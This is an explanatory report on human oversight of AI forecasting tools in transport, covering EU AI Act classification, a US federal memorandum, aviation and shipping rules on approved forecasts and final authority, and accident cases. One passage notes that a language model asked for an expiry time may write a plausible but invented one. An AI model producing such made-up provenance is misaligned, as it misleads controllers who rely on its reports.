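Classification depends on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This matters for language models, which providers often sell for almost any use. If a provider presents an assistant as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude a use that the sales material shows, such as running a traffic control room.

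A deployer can also change a system's classification. If a road authority takes a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk and connects it to traffic signals as a safety component, the authority may take on the provider's obligations. These are much heavier than a deployer's because they cover the system's design and documentation.

Splitting a system into parts does not avoid the rules either. The draft treats AI systems, including groups of AI agents, as one system if they work together towards a high-risk purpose. A model that only forecasts queues would therefore count as part of a signal controller if the controller used its forecasts to set the lights.

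Forecasts about staff can be high-risk for reasons unrelated to infrastructure. Another entry in Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. It would probably cover a tool that predicts which drivers will call in sick and assigns shifts accordingly. A bus company using such a tool could have oversight duties for its rosters but none for its flood forecasts.

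### Trains, aircraft and ships

Aviation, rail and marine equipment come under a separate test for products. An AI system is high-risk under this test if it is a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product. The European Commission gives the example of a train's AI system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments.

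The draft uses both halves of the definition of a safety component. It counts missed detections, false alarms, drift and late outputs as possible failures. An onboard train system that predicts bearing failures could qualify as a safety component because its purpose is to detect worn safety-related parts, or because a missed warning would leave the train running in a dangerous state. A delay forecast would not qualify on either ground, because the draft does not count inconvenience or minor loss of service as dangers.

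Articles 14 and 26, which contain the main oversight duties, do not apply directly to aviation, rail or marine systems, even high-risk ones. The Act divides the listed product laws into two groups and applies its full requirements only to Section A, which includes cableways. Aviation, rail and marine equipment are in Section B. Osborne Clarke's text shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems connected with Section B products. Some of those articles require the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules under the sectoral laws.

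Those technical requirements include Article 14, which governs how providers design a system for oversight, but not Article 26, which governs deployers and is in a different part of the Act. Future rail or aviation rules may therefore require that a person can override the system, but might not place the AI Act's duties on the company that employs that person. For now, an airline or railway has to check its own sector's safety law for oversight duties.

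### Checking the Commission's examples

The draft's examples include several forecasts and warning systems. The table lists those closest to transport, and some from water and electricity that raise the same problem.

| What the system does | High-risk? | Main reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Limits harm to road users |
| Recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quays | Yes | Helps prevent a collapse |
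| Links live water levels to lock management | Yes | Detects situations that may lead to harm |
| Translates between control centres, drivers and passengers | Yes | Contributes to safe public transport |
| Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Fits the definition of a safety component |
| Detects anomalies to support critical grid decisions | Yes | No separate reason |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering changes | No | Provides insights only |
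| Predicts maintenance needs | No | One precaution among several |
| Warns grid controllers of likely outages | No | Adds to the controllers' options |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | No direct link to potential harm |

Traffic lights are the clearest case. If the software gives two conflicting streams of traffic a green light, it creates a danger before anyone in the control room can respond. An analytics platform that displays the same traffic on a screen affects the street only when someone acts on what it shows.

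Predictive maintenance is harder to classify, because the draft's list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that need replacement. Yet the draft places its example of a predictive maintenance tool outside the high-risk class, because the tool is one precaution among others and the infrastructure can operate safely without it. The two passages are compatible only if the availability of a backup matters more than the task the tool performs. On that reading, a tool that supplements regular inspections would not be high-risk, but one that replaces them could be. The draft supports this reading in another passage, under which providers should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

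The draft places traffic analytics outside the high-risk category partly because traffic systems "can function without it". A bridge can also be managed without the bridge system, but the draft compares that system to an emergency button and calls it an additional safety component. The comparison is fair, because a bridge works without an emergency button until something goes wrong. An operator therefore can't show that a tool is low-risk merely by showing that the service runs without it.

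The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. The draft classifies anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not a tool that warns the control centre of an impending outage. It says a malfunction in imbalance forecasting can affect grid stability and lead to supply problems, yet finds no direct link to harm. The European Commission repeats these examples in its online guidance, so the inconsistency is not confined to the draft.

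An underpass flood forecast could count as high-risk or low-risk. If the tool lowers a barrier by itself, it closely resembles the high-risk examples. If it shows a controller a probability of flooding, it resembles the outage warning, but also the sewage forecast and the water-level system. To classify it as low-risk, a provider would need to show what else would keep cars out of the water if the forecast were wrong, such as an independent float switch.

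No final version of the guidelines seems to have appeared. The European Commission's online summary, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes them as a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026. A week after comments closed, Mayer Brown (2026) listed the classification guidelines as a draft but separate guidelines on transparency as final. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Uuk (2026) does not mention its adoption among the latest developments listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November.

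The examples could therefore still change. Secure Privacy expects market authorities to start from the guidelines anyway, and advises any company that departs from them to keep a written record of its reasons. This is sensible for a flood tool, because the company may have to choose between two examples.

### The argument for leaving forecasts out

Most of the exclusions rest on an argument with three premises: oversight duties should depend on whether a system has a direct safety function, a forecast only provides information, and a person stands between the forecast and any harm. If all three hold, the person already provides the protection and the Act does not need to regulate the forecast.

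The main reasons for tying duties to a direct safety function are practical. Controllers rely on clocks, weather bulletins, telephone calls and timetables, and an error in any of them can contribute to an accident. If every AI system that supplied useful information were classed as high-risk, a road authority might owe the same duties for a traffic map as for a system that controls traffic signals. A narrow class lets providers and regulators concentrate on systems that can do harm by themselves. Some harmful errors will still come from systems outside the class, and the statute's reference to dangerous failure suggests that lawmakers did not want to ignore all of them.

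Whether a forecast only informs depends on what it is connected to. A queue forecast shown on a screen only informs the operator, but it helps set the lights if it is sent to a signal controller. A system similar to Traffic-R1, the language model that ran signals at ten intersections, would therefore be regulated if a critical entity used it in the EU. But a prediction can count as a safety component even with no stated connection to a control system, as the sewage example shows.

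The draft seems inconsistent about whether human involvement affects a system's classification. Under its general section, human involvement has no effect on whether a system belongs in Annex III, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Yet the draft places the outage tool outside Annex III partly because the tool "only enriches the decision-making options" of the grid controllers, and the imbalance example mentions human supervision. These passages could be reconciled by treating the controller's role as evidence of the system's purpose, since a system that sends suggestions to a person may have a less direct safety function than one that acts on its own.

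That reading still depends on the person making a real decision. Suppose a flood tool issues 1,000 forecasts, of which 20 are wrong, and the controller follows 980 and rejects 20. If the controller rejects exactly the wrong ones, every error is caught. If the controller rejects forecasts at random, the expected number of errors caught is 0.4. The controller follows the tool 98% of the time in both cases, so an authority has to look at which forecasts the controller rejects. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, makes it unsafe to assume that the controller rejects the right ones.

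A slow tool can also leave the controller too little time to disagree with it. The draft's test for infrastructure does not depend on how long the person has to decide, what other information is available or how often the person has disagreed before.

The draft's discussion of the outage tool also covers only false warnings, which create no outage. But a controller who depends on the warnings may stop watching the load closely, and a missed warning can then allow an outage that the controller would otherwise have prevented. The draft's product section lists missed detections among the failures that can make a system dangerous. The same reasoning would make the outage tool a harder case than the draft suggests.

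Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission places less trust in people who receive advice. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that only performs a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files. The Commission would refuse this exemption to a system that makes a specific recommendation about a case, because such a system "plays a decisive role in the assessment or the decision". It therefore treats a recommendation to a benefits officer as decisive, but a warning to a grid controller as merely adding an option. Legally, the exemption arises only after a system meets an Annex III description, and the grid tool does not meet one. That explains the order of the tests but gives no reason to think that controllers are more independent than benefits officers.

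The argument is strongest for forecasts whose errors are visible and leave time to respond, such as a prediction of tomorrow's traffic, and weakest for a safety warning that the controller cannot check and nearly always follows. The classification determines only whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. An operator's other safety obligations apply either way.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

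Where the Act's full requirements apply, Article 14 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures have to suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. The provider can build them into the system or specify steps for the deployer to take. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
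- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Suppose a designated road authority has a flood tool that closes an underpass automatically. The provider might display the age of each gauge reading so that controllers can monitor the tool. Controllers would also need a way to keep the barrier down when the tool forecasts a dry road but a camera shows water.

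Under Article 26, the road authority, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night controller who understands the tool but needs a manager's permission to close the road may lack the authority that the article requires. A controller who is formally allowed to override the tool but expects a reprimand for every unnecessary closure may also lack it.

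The deployer must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as it controls them. A road authority controls the condition and placement of water gauges it owns. It has less control over a rainfall feed it buys, but can still check that the feed covers the right catchment. The authority must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. Before introducing a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. Article 26 also sets duties on logs and serious incidents.

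Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer has to catch. Article 14 requires a design that enables people to notice and override a bad output, and Article 26 requires suitable people to oversee the system. An authority could meet both on paper with trained staff, a clear display and a working override button, and still have controllers who miss most of the tool's mistakes. It would need test results to know how many mistakes they catch.

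Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which includes most forecasting tools in a control room. The legislators evidently saw over-reliance as a problem for decision support, but the draft's test for infrastructure would exclude much of that software from the article. An operator with a low-risk forecasting tool could reasonably use the five abilities in Article 14 as a voluntary checklist.

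Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, and Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Systems under the critical infrastructure entry, including road traffic systems, are exempt, so a public road authority would not have to complete the template for its flood tool. It might have to complete one for a high-risk staffing tool.

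### Dates and AI literacy

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The amendment delayed the rules for Annex III systems, including those for road traffic, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but no published standard covers human oversight yet, so a company designing an override function today has to interpret Article 14 largely for itself.

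The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Sources differ on the cut-off date. The European Commission's draft repeats the original date of 2 August 2026, while McCann FitzGerald gives 2 December 2027. A private motorway company that buys a tool between those dates should settle in the contract who will pay for compliance if the earlier date applies.

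Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. In its 2024 wording, it obliged providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of the AI systems they used, taking into account the staff's experience and the setting. The duty was not limited to high-risk systems, so it covered the station employee using the timetable assistant as well as the controller using the flood tool.

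In November 2025, the Commission proposed to replace companies' AI literacy obligation with one on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. Later negotiations changed many parts of the proposal, so neither the 2024 wording nor the proposal is a reliable guide to what companies must do now, and the current duty needs checking against the amended Act. Uuk reports that governments compared their experience of putting AI literacy into practice at a meeting on 18 November 2026.

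### The test for US federal agencies

US federal policy classifies AI by the decisions it informs rather than by the software's function. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision.

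The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of traffic control systems. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting its finding that a particular use does not meet the definition. A traffic tool that only produces monthly statistics, for example, might not meet it.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must train the people who use it and provide human oversight, with a way to intervene when the system fails. They must also let affected people appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. Under the memorandum, agencies had a year to adopt these practices and had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

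The fact that the controller follows 98% of forecasts does not affect the classification in the EU draft, but under M-25-21 it is evidence that the forecast is a principal basis for the decision, which makes the tool more likely to be high-impact. Agreement alone would not prove that the controller relies on the forecast, because the controller might reach the same conclusion from cameras and gauges. An agency could test this by asking controllers to record their own judgement before they see the forecast.

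"Principal basis" is also imprecise. Suppose the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, uses an AI forecast of thunderstorms to decide whether to hold departures. If managers hold flights mainly because of the forecast, it probably meets the test. If they also weigh radar, pilots' reports and a human meteorologist's advice, whether the forecast meets the test depends on how much each source contributed to the decision, which the managers may not know.

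M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, including when contractors run AI on their behalf. State highway departments, city transit agencies and private railways can use its test but don't have to. For example, a federal agency that closes a flooded road in a national park because of an AI forecast may have to test the tool and train its staff under the memorandum. A county that uses the same tool to close the next stretch of road has no such duty under the memorandum.

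## Approved information and final authority in aviation and shipping

A railway or county that AI law does not cover can still copy the safety rules under which airlines and shipping companies have acted on forecasts for decades. Those rules apply whether or not AI is involved. They specify which information a person may rely on and for how long. They also determine which decision is final when two people disagree and, in one narrow case, when a person disagrees with a machine.

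### Weather sources an airline may use

US federal regulations distinguish weather reports, which describe observed conditions, from forecasts. *Subpart E—Approval of Routes*, in the online edition of those regulations (eCFR), allows an airline flying within the 48 contiguous states to use a weather report "to control flight" only if the National Weather Service, or a source it has approved, prepared the report. The airline must use forecasts prepared from approved reports, and it needs an approved system for obtaining forecasts of dangerous weather such as thunderstorms and low-altitude wind shear.

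Under this wording, the data matter more than the forecasting method. The wording does not exclude a machine-learning forecast made from approved reports just because software learned the rules, but it might exclude a forecast that an experienced meteorologist made using unapproved private sensors.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also regulates US airlines, wants to change the rule. The FAA's *Flexibility Enhancements of Weather Reporting Systems* (2026), a proposal published in May, explains that the weather service no longer issues the reports that the regulation names. The service handed most of that work to the FAA in 2013. The regulation's approved source has therefore been out of date for more than a decade, and airlines that wanted an alternative usually had to seek an exemption.

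The proposal would let the FAA approve third-party weather reports. It would also require forecasts used to control flights to come from the weather service or an FAA-approved source, so the test would become who made the forecast rather than what data it used. An airline could not release a flight on a forecast from its own language model without FAA approval, however good the data. Comments closed on 22 June 2026, and the regulation had not changed as of mid-August.

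These restrictions apply to controlling a flight, and companies may use other forecasts for other purposes. Daniel Harris, a charter broker quoted by Aviation International News, built a briefing system that starts tracking the weather seven days before a trip. That is a reasonable way to warn a client, but the charter company flying the trip still needs an approved source wherever the rules require a forecast.

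The FAA sometimes accepts a weaker source if the airline adds a margin. When an airport's sensor fails to report temperature or air pressure, an airline can, with approval from its local FAA office, use calculated values from the weather service's Real-Time Mesoscale Analysis, which covers about 540 airports. If the pressure setting is missing, the airline must use an adjusted pressure, raise the minimum cloud ceiling by 100 feet and add half a mile to the minimum visibility, according to *FAA Revises Real-time Weather Analysis Guidance Following Operator Feedback* (Wilder, 2026). An approach that normally needs a 200-foot ceiling and half a mile of visibility would then need 300 feet and one mile.

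The notice behind this arrangement, the FAA's *National Weather Service (NWS) Real-Time Mesoscale Analysis (RTMA)*, does not have the force of law, but its conditions still matter in practice because the airline needs the approval. A road authority could use the same approach without a regulator. If a water gauge fails and software estimates the level from neighbouring gauges, the authority could keep using the flood forecast but close the underpass at a lower predicted depth.

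### How long a forecast stays valid

An aerodrome forecast, known as a TAF, is a short coded statement of the wind, visibility, weather and cloud expected at an airport. It includes its period of validity as a group such as "0512/0618", which means from 12:00 on the 5th of the month until 18:00 on the 6th, in Coordinated Universal Time.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for these forecasts. Member countries must follow its standards unless they notify a difference, but they agree only to try to follow its recommended practices. ICAO's *Meteorological Service for International Air Navigation* (2025) recommends that a TAF be valid for 6 to 30 hours, and that a new one be issued every three hours if the validity period is under 12 hours and every six hours otherwise. A new forecast automatically cancels the old one for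 any period they share, so a 30-hour TAF is normally in use for only six hours.

Binding standards require the forecasting office to keep each airport forecast (TAF) under continuous review and amend it promptly when necessary. If the office cannot do that, it must cancel the forecast, even if nothing suggests the forecast is wrong. The office must also ensure that an airport never has more than one valid TAF, so a pilot and a dispatcher with different versions can find out which one is valid.

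Forecasts of faster-changing conditions are valid for shorter periods. A landing forecast attached to a weather report is valid for two hours. A warning of en-route hazards such as severe icing is valid for at most four hours, or six for volcanic ash and tropical cyclones, and the issuing office has to cancel it earlier if the hazard has gone.

ICAO also requires recipients to understand a number in a forecast as the "most probable value" during the forecast period. Many machine-learning models instead produce an average, so someone who reads both kinds of forecast in the same way will misunderstand one of them. Suppose visibility will be 5,000 metres if fog clears and 500 metres if it persists, and the fog has a 60% chance of clearing. The most probable value is 5,000 metres, but the average is 3,200 metres, which would not occur in either case.

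A valid forecast may still rest on old observations. The FAA's *Overview of Aviation Weather Information*, a chapter of its weather handbook, uses "latency" for the total time between an event and its appearance on the user's screen. Ground radar images in a weather app may be 5 to 15 minutes old, or older. Pilots may therefore use these images to stay well clear of thunderstorms, but never to find a way through a line of storms.

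### Dates for aeronautical data and sea charts

A pilot who uses outdated information about runways, radio frequencies or approach procedures can have an accident. Under ICAO's *Aeronautical Information Updates* (2018), significant planned changes take effect on common dates 28 days apart. Users must receive the information at least 28 days before it takes effect, and it must normally stay unchanged for another 28 days afterwards. If there is nothing to change, the national information service sends a notice marked "NIL" so that recipients know they haven't missed a message. A separate notice, the NOTAM, covers temporary and short-notice changes such as a closed runway.

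An airline needs an approved system for collecting these data and distributing them to its staff. A language model that searches the same documents could present a future change as current. On 5 December 2026, for example, its collection might already hold a runway change that takes effect on 24 December. Software that prefers the newest document would then describe a runway layout that does not exist yet. The publication date alone would not reveal the error. ICAO lists the effective date separately from the dates of publication and latest reception.

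Shipping has no equivalent common date for updates. Regulation 27 of chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires the charts and publications needed for a voyage to be "adequate and up to date". Governments publish corrections, often weekly, and the ship has to apply them. A company can't meet this duty just by subscribing to the corrections, because the duty applies to the charts on board.

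A nautical chart corrected last week can still show depths measured with a lead line in the nineteenth century. Hydrographic offices therefore rate the data in each area of an electronic chart by how accurately and completely surveyors measured the seabed. For an AI-generated forecast, the equivalent is a drainage plan reissued this year that still contains a flood map from 1998.

### A "valid until" mark for a language model's answer

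Suppose that at 14:25 a road controller receives a message from a language model that an underpass has a 20% chance of flooding before 16:00. The probability comes from a conventional flood model. A mark like those in aviation would have to include more than an expiry time.

| What the mark states | Example | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Place and period of the forecast | Mill Lane underpass, 14:25 to 16:00 | Validity period of a TAF |
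| Time of the oldest important observation | Water gauge, 14:10 | Observation time on a weather report |
| When to stop relying on the answer | 14:40, or sooner if withdrawn | Replacement and cancellation of a TAF |
| Documents used, with effective dates | Pump instructions, in force since 3 March | The 28-day cycle |
| Origin of the figure | Flood model; wording by a language model | "AUTO" on automatic weather reports |
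| Who or what withdraws the answer | Control-room software | Continuous review by the forecasting office |

The mark needs two end times because the forecast covers the period to 16:00, but the controller should not rely on it for that long. In this example the gauge reports every half hour, so a new reading is due at 14:40 and could change the answer. The answer expires when its fastest-changing input is next due for an update, even though the timetable it also uses is valid until mid-December.

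The surrounding software should produce the mark from its records of the data the model receives. The model's knowledge cutoff cannot serve as the mark because it does not show the age of data received later. A language model asked to add an expiry time may write a plausible one unrelated to the gauge. Draft guidance for FAA inspectors, archived in 2012, required each weather report to include the time of observation "to establish relevance of the report", and an invented time would defeat that purpose.

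Continuous review is the hardest part to copy. A TAF remains valid because a forecasting office is watching the weather, whereas a chatbot's answer usually stays on the screen, unreviewed, after the conversation ends. The operator can have software repeat the query when new data arrive and withdraw the old answer, or it can set each answer to expire very quickly. It also needs a rule for duplicate queries, because two controllers who ask the same question a minute apart may receive different answers, and without a common record both would appear valid.

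FAA weather briefers may translate and interpret available forecasts for pilots, but may not make original ones. An operator could set the same limit for a language model and check that each forecast figure in its answer appears in an approved source.

### Dispatcher and captain

Even with approved information, someone must still decide whether a flight should go. Under eCFR's *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, a US airline flight on a domestic route cannot start unless an aircraft dispatcher specifically authorises it, except when resuming after some short intermediate stops. The dispatcher must be "thoroughly familiar" with the reported and forecast weather on the route, and must give the captain all available reports and forecasts of weather that may affect safety.

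The dispatcher and captain are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight, according to the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), while the airline remains responsible for operational control as a whole. The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), which is guidance rather than law, says joint responsibility is meant to minimise decision errors. By signing the release, both people agree to all its terms, and both must agree again to any change that requires an amendment.

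Once the flight is under way, the captain may not continue towards the planned airport if either the captain or the dispatcher believes that the flight can't be completed safely. The only exception is when the captain thinks there is no safer course, and the law then treats continuing as an emergency. Either person's doubt is therefore normally enough to change the plan, although both must agree before the flight can begin.

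The forecast also limits what captains and dispatchers can decide. A dispatcher generally can't release a flight under instrument rules unless reports or forecasts show that the weather at the destination will meet the minimum when the flight arrives. A captain's hunch that fog will lift does not satisfy this requirement, though a hunch that it will thicken is a good reason to wait.

The rules also allow for forecast errors. A domestic flight under instrument rules needs an alternate airport unless the destination forecast for an hour either side of arrival shows a ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles. If the forecast is marginal for both the destination and the first alternate, the dispatcher must name a second alternate.

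Suppose an airline gives its dispatchers an experimental AI tool, and it predicts thunderstorms where the approved forecast shows none. The regulations cited here do not specify whether the tool's output counts as an "available" forecast that the dispatcher must pass on. On a cautious reading, the dispatcher should tell the captain about the prediction and explain that its source is unapproved. Either of them could then delay the flight. If instead the approved forecast showed thunderstorms and only the AI tool predicted clear skies, the tool's forecast could not justify departure. An unapproved tool can therefore be useful as a reason for extra caution long before an airline could rely on it to proceed.

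Joint responsibility works less well if both people depend on the same evidence. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each would notice 80% of unsafe plans. If their errors were independent, together they would miss 4%. If both relied on one display and overlooked the same errors, they would miss 20%, no fewer than one person would miss alone. An airline introducing an AI forecast should therefore ask whether the captain has another way to check it.

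Commercial pressure also threatens this arrangement. The FAA wrote its guidance after a fatal accident in January 2000 led US accident investigators to recommend that airlines stop suggesting continued flight for the sake of the schedule. In it, the FAA warns airlines that business aims must not override the safety concerns of the captain or dispatcher, and that people without operational authority must not impede those who have it. The same should apply to software. If a scheduling assistant releases the crew and rebooks the passengers before the dispatcher has approved a diversion, the dispatcher will find it harder to refuse the diversion.

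The FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), also proposed in May, would require dispatchers to work from designated centres except when an emergency puts a centre out of action.

### The ship's master

At sea, the master has the final decision on safety and environmental protection. Under regulation 34-1 of SOLAS chapter V, no one, including the owner, charterer or operating company, may prevent the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life or protection of the marine environment. The International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, requires the company to state clearly that the master has overriding authority on these matters.

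This protection matters for weather routing, in which a service on shore recommends a route based on forecasts of wind and waves. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, recognised in a 1983 resolution, A.528(13), that routing can improve safety. It recommended that governments tell their ships about available services, particularly those listed by the World Meteorological Organization. This recommendation does not oblige a master to follow a suggested route. If a service uses AI to choose the route, regulation 34-1 still protects a master who turns away from a storm that the software has underestimated.

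The protection covers only judgements about safety and the environment, not other preferences about the route. In 1994 the bulk carrier *Hill Harmony* twice took a longer course across the Pacific than the one its charterer had ordered on the advice of a weather routing company. The arbitrators found no adequate safety reason for the detours, and in 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided the dispute in the charterer's favour. A master who rejects a route would therefore be wise to record the forecast, the ship's condition and the danger the route posed.

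Regulation 29 of SOLAS chapter III requires every passenger ship to have a "decision support system" on the bridge for managing emergencies, though the term here means something much simpler than AI. The minimum is a printed plan that covers foreseeable emergencies, such as fire, damage to the ship and pollution, and helps the master deal with several at once. The ship's national authority may also accept a computer system that contains the same information and lists recommended actions, but only in addition to the printed plan.

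The printed plan remains available in a power failure, and its advice does not depend on how somebody words a question. However, it cannot take account of live conditions, and the main attraction of software is that it can. A railway control room could combine the two in the same way, with a printed flood procedure that works without the forecast and a forecasting tool that helps staff start the procedure sooner.

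### The Überlingen collision

A rule can protect a person's final decision without specifying which instruction that person should follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision.

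A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the crew obeyed the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend without knowing about the TCAS commands. Both aircraft descended and collided just over half a minute after the first TCAS commands. All 71 people on board died.

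In its 2004 report, Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation identified the immediate causes as the late response by air traffic control and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS command. It also found that the controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts on the controller's display and interrupted the main telephone system.

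The pilots also had poor guidance on which instruction took priority. The investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated following air traffic control as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. A similar conflict over Japan in January 2001 had brought two airliners dangerously close, and about 100 people were injured in the evasive manoeuvre.

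ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

This is hard to reconcile with a general principle that humans should always prevail over machines. The Tupolev's captain had final authority and used it to follow another human. The later rule requires pilots to prefer the machine, and in this situation there are good reasons for that. The two aircraft's TCAS units exchange data directly and coordinate their commands, so one crew climbs while the other descends. There is no time for discussion, and TCAS has a single, narrow function that regulators have examined in detail. None of this applies to a language model predicting congestion,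 so Überlingen provides little support for giving its output the same priority.

The collision does show the value of agreeing on an order of priority before a conflict arises. For example, if an underpass has both an AI flood forecast and a float switch, the road authority should decide in advance that the road closes when the switch detects water, even if the forecast is for a dry road. Everyone affected also needs to follow the same rule. The Boeing's crew followed the rule that later became standard, but this could not protect them while the other crew followed a different one. Two neighbouring railways that use separate forecasts to decide which trains wait could make the same kind of mistake, with much milder results.

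### Accidents with electronic charts

Most large ships now navigate with an Electronic Chart Display and Information System, or ECDIS, which shows the ship's position on an official chart and can warn of shallow water ahead. The SOLAS convention accepts it in place of paper charts. Accident investigators have repeatedly found that officers had trusted the planned track on the screen without checking whether it was safe.

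The tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait in September 2013. According to the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, an inexperienced junior officer had planned a route directly over the bank, and the master had not checked it. The officer on watch followed the route on the display. The audible alarm was not working, and the officer took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

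The cargo ship *Muros* ran aground on Haisborough Sand, off eastern England, in December 2016. The second officer had changed the route less than three hours earlier, and the master had neither seen nor approved the change. Investigators found that the officer had checked the new track by eye on a chart with too little detail and ignored warnings about the sandbank from the navigation system's automatic route check. Someone had also disabled the alarms that might have given a last warning.

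On *Muros*, the officer relied too heavily on a line on the screen and too little on the software's warnings about that line, so "over-reliance" describes only part of what went wrong. An instruction to trust the system less could have led the officer to give the warnings even less weight. In both accidents, the master's final authority gave no protection because the master did not examine the route. A transport operator that reserves a decision for a senior manager needs to make sure the manager sees late changes as well as the original plan.

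A 2021 joint study of ECDIS by the British and Danish investigation agencies suggests why officers switch alarms off. Users valued seeing the ship's position in real time, but many found the alarms frequent and unhelpful. These findings point to the equipment's design as well as its users' discipline. Liotta, of FlyExclusive, describes a similar lapse with AI. Aviation International News quotes him as saying that users check its answers at first, and then "you get a little bit lazy because it's always right".

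A "valid until" label may not stop operators from using an expired forecast. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose more than 30 hours earlier, and the receiver had since been estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. Small letters on its display indicated the change, but the officers didn't notice them. The US National Transportation Safety Board named over-reliance on the automated bridge system among the causes. The officers could have discovered the error by checking the position against an independent radio navigation receiver on board. The accident is a reason to remove an expired forecast from the screen or make it unusable, since a small date in the corner is easy to miss.

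### AI for US air traffic controllers

Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy*, a news story on the aviation site AVweb, that AI will at first give US air traffic controllers information and will not make operational decisions independently. Sean Duffy, the US transport secretary, described "a slow roll into the airspace" in September 2026 and gave the example of finding routes around or through bad weather. In June the FAA had awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for AI software at the agency's national command centre.

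AVweb summarises the plan as AI under "human oversight", although Duffy does not use the phrase in the remarks it quotes. The statement sets a general direction but omits most of what aviation's existing rules specify for other information, and it does not define the boundary between informing and deciding. A weather map is clearly information, but a list of routes with the best one highlighted is closer to a recommendation, and a busy controller may accept the highlighted route every time.

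The reported remarks also don't identify who would oversee the software. It could be the controller speaking to the pilot, a supervisor, or the traffic managers at the command centre, and each has different information and a different amount of time. The remarks don't mention how old the weather data may be, when a suggested route expires, or what the controller should do if the route conflicts with another tool. Duffy distinguished these tools from the more advanced general-purpose models that have caused concern. Using simpler tools may reduce some risks, but even a simple program can send an aircraft towards a storm if its radar image is 15 minutes old.

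Some existing rules would fill part of the gap. If the FAA's use counts as high-impact under memorandum M-25-21, that policy's duties on testing, training and intervention apply. The dispatcher and captain must also still agree to any amendment to an airliner's release. But the command centre could send a new route to the dispatcher, who passes it to the captain, and all three could accept it after looking at the same AI-generated forecast, without anyone checking the weather independently.

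## Approving a forecasting tool and monitoring it in service

Tool approval is an organisation's decision about whether staff may use a forecasting tool, for which purposes and under which conditions. The organisation makes this decision before anyone reviews a forecast, and it shapes the decisions staff make later, such as when several people accept a route after looking at the same forecast. Approval is also the best time to look for weaknesses that a controller with two minutes to spare can't investigate, such as a season in which the tool hasn't been tested or a data feed that often fails.

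Europe's railways and air traffic services already have binding methods for deciding whether to approve a forecasting tool. These methods cover changes to a control room's software, procedures and duties, although they don't mention AI.

### When a railway change is significant

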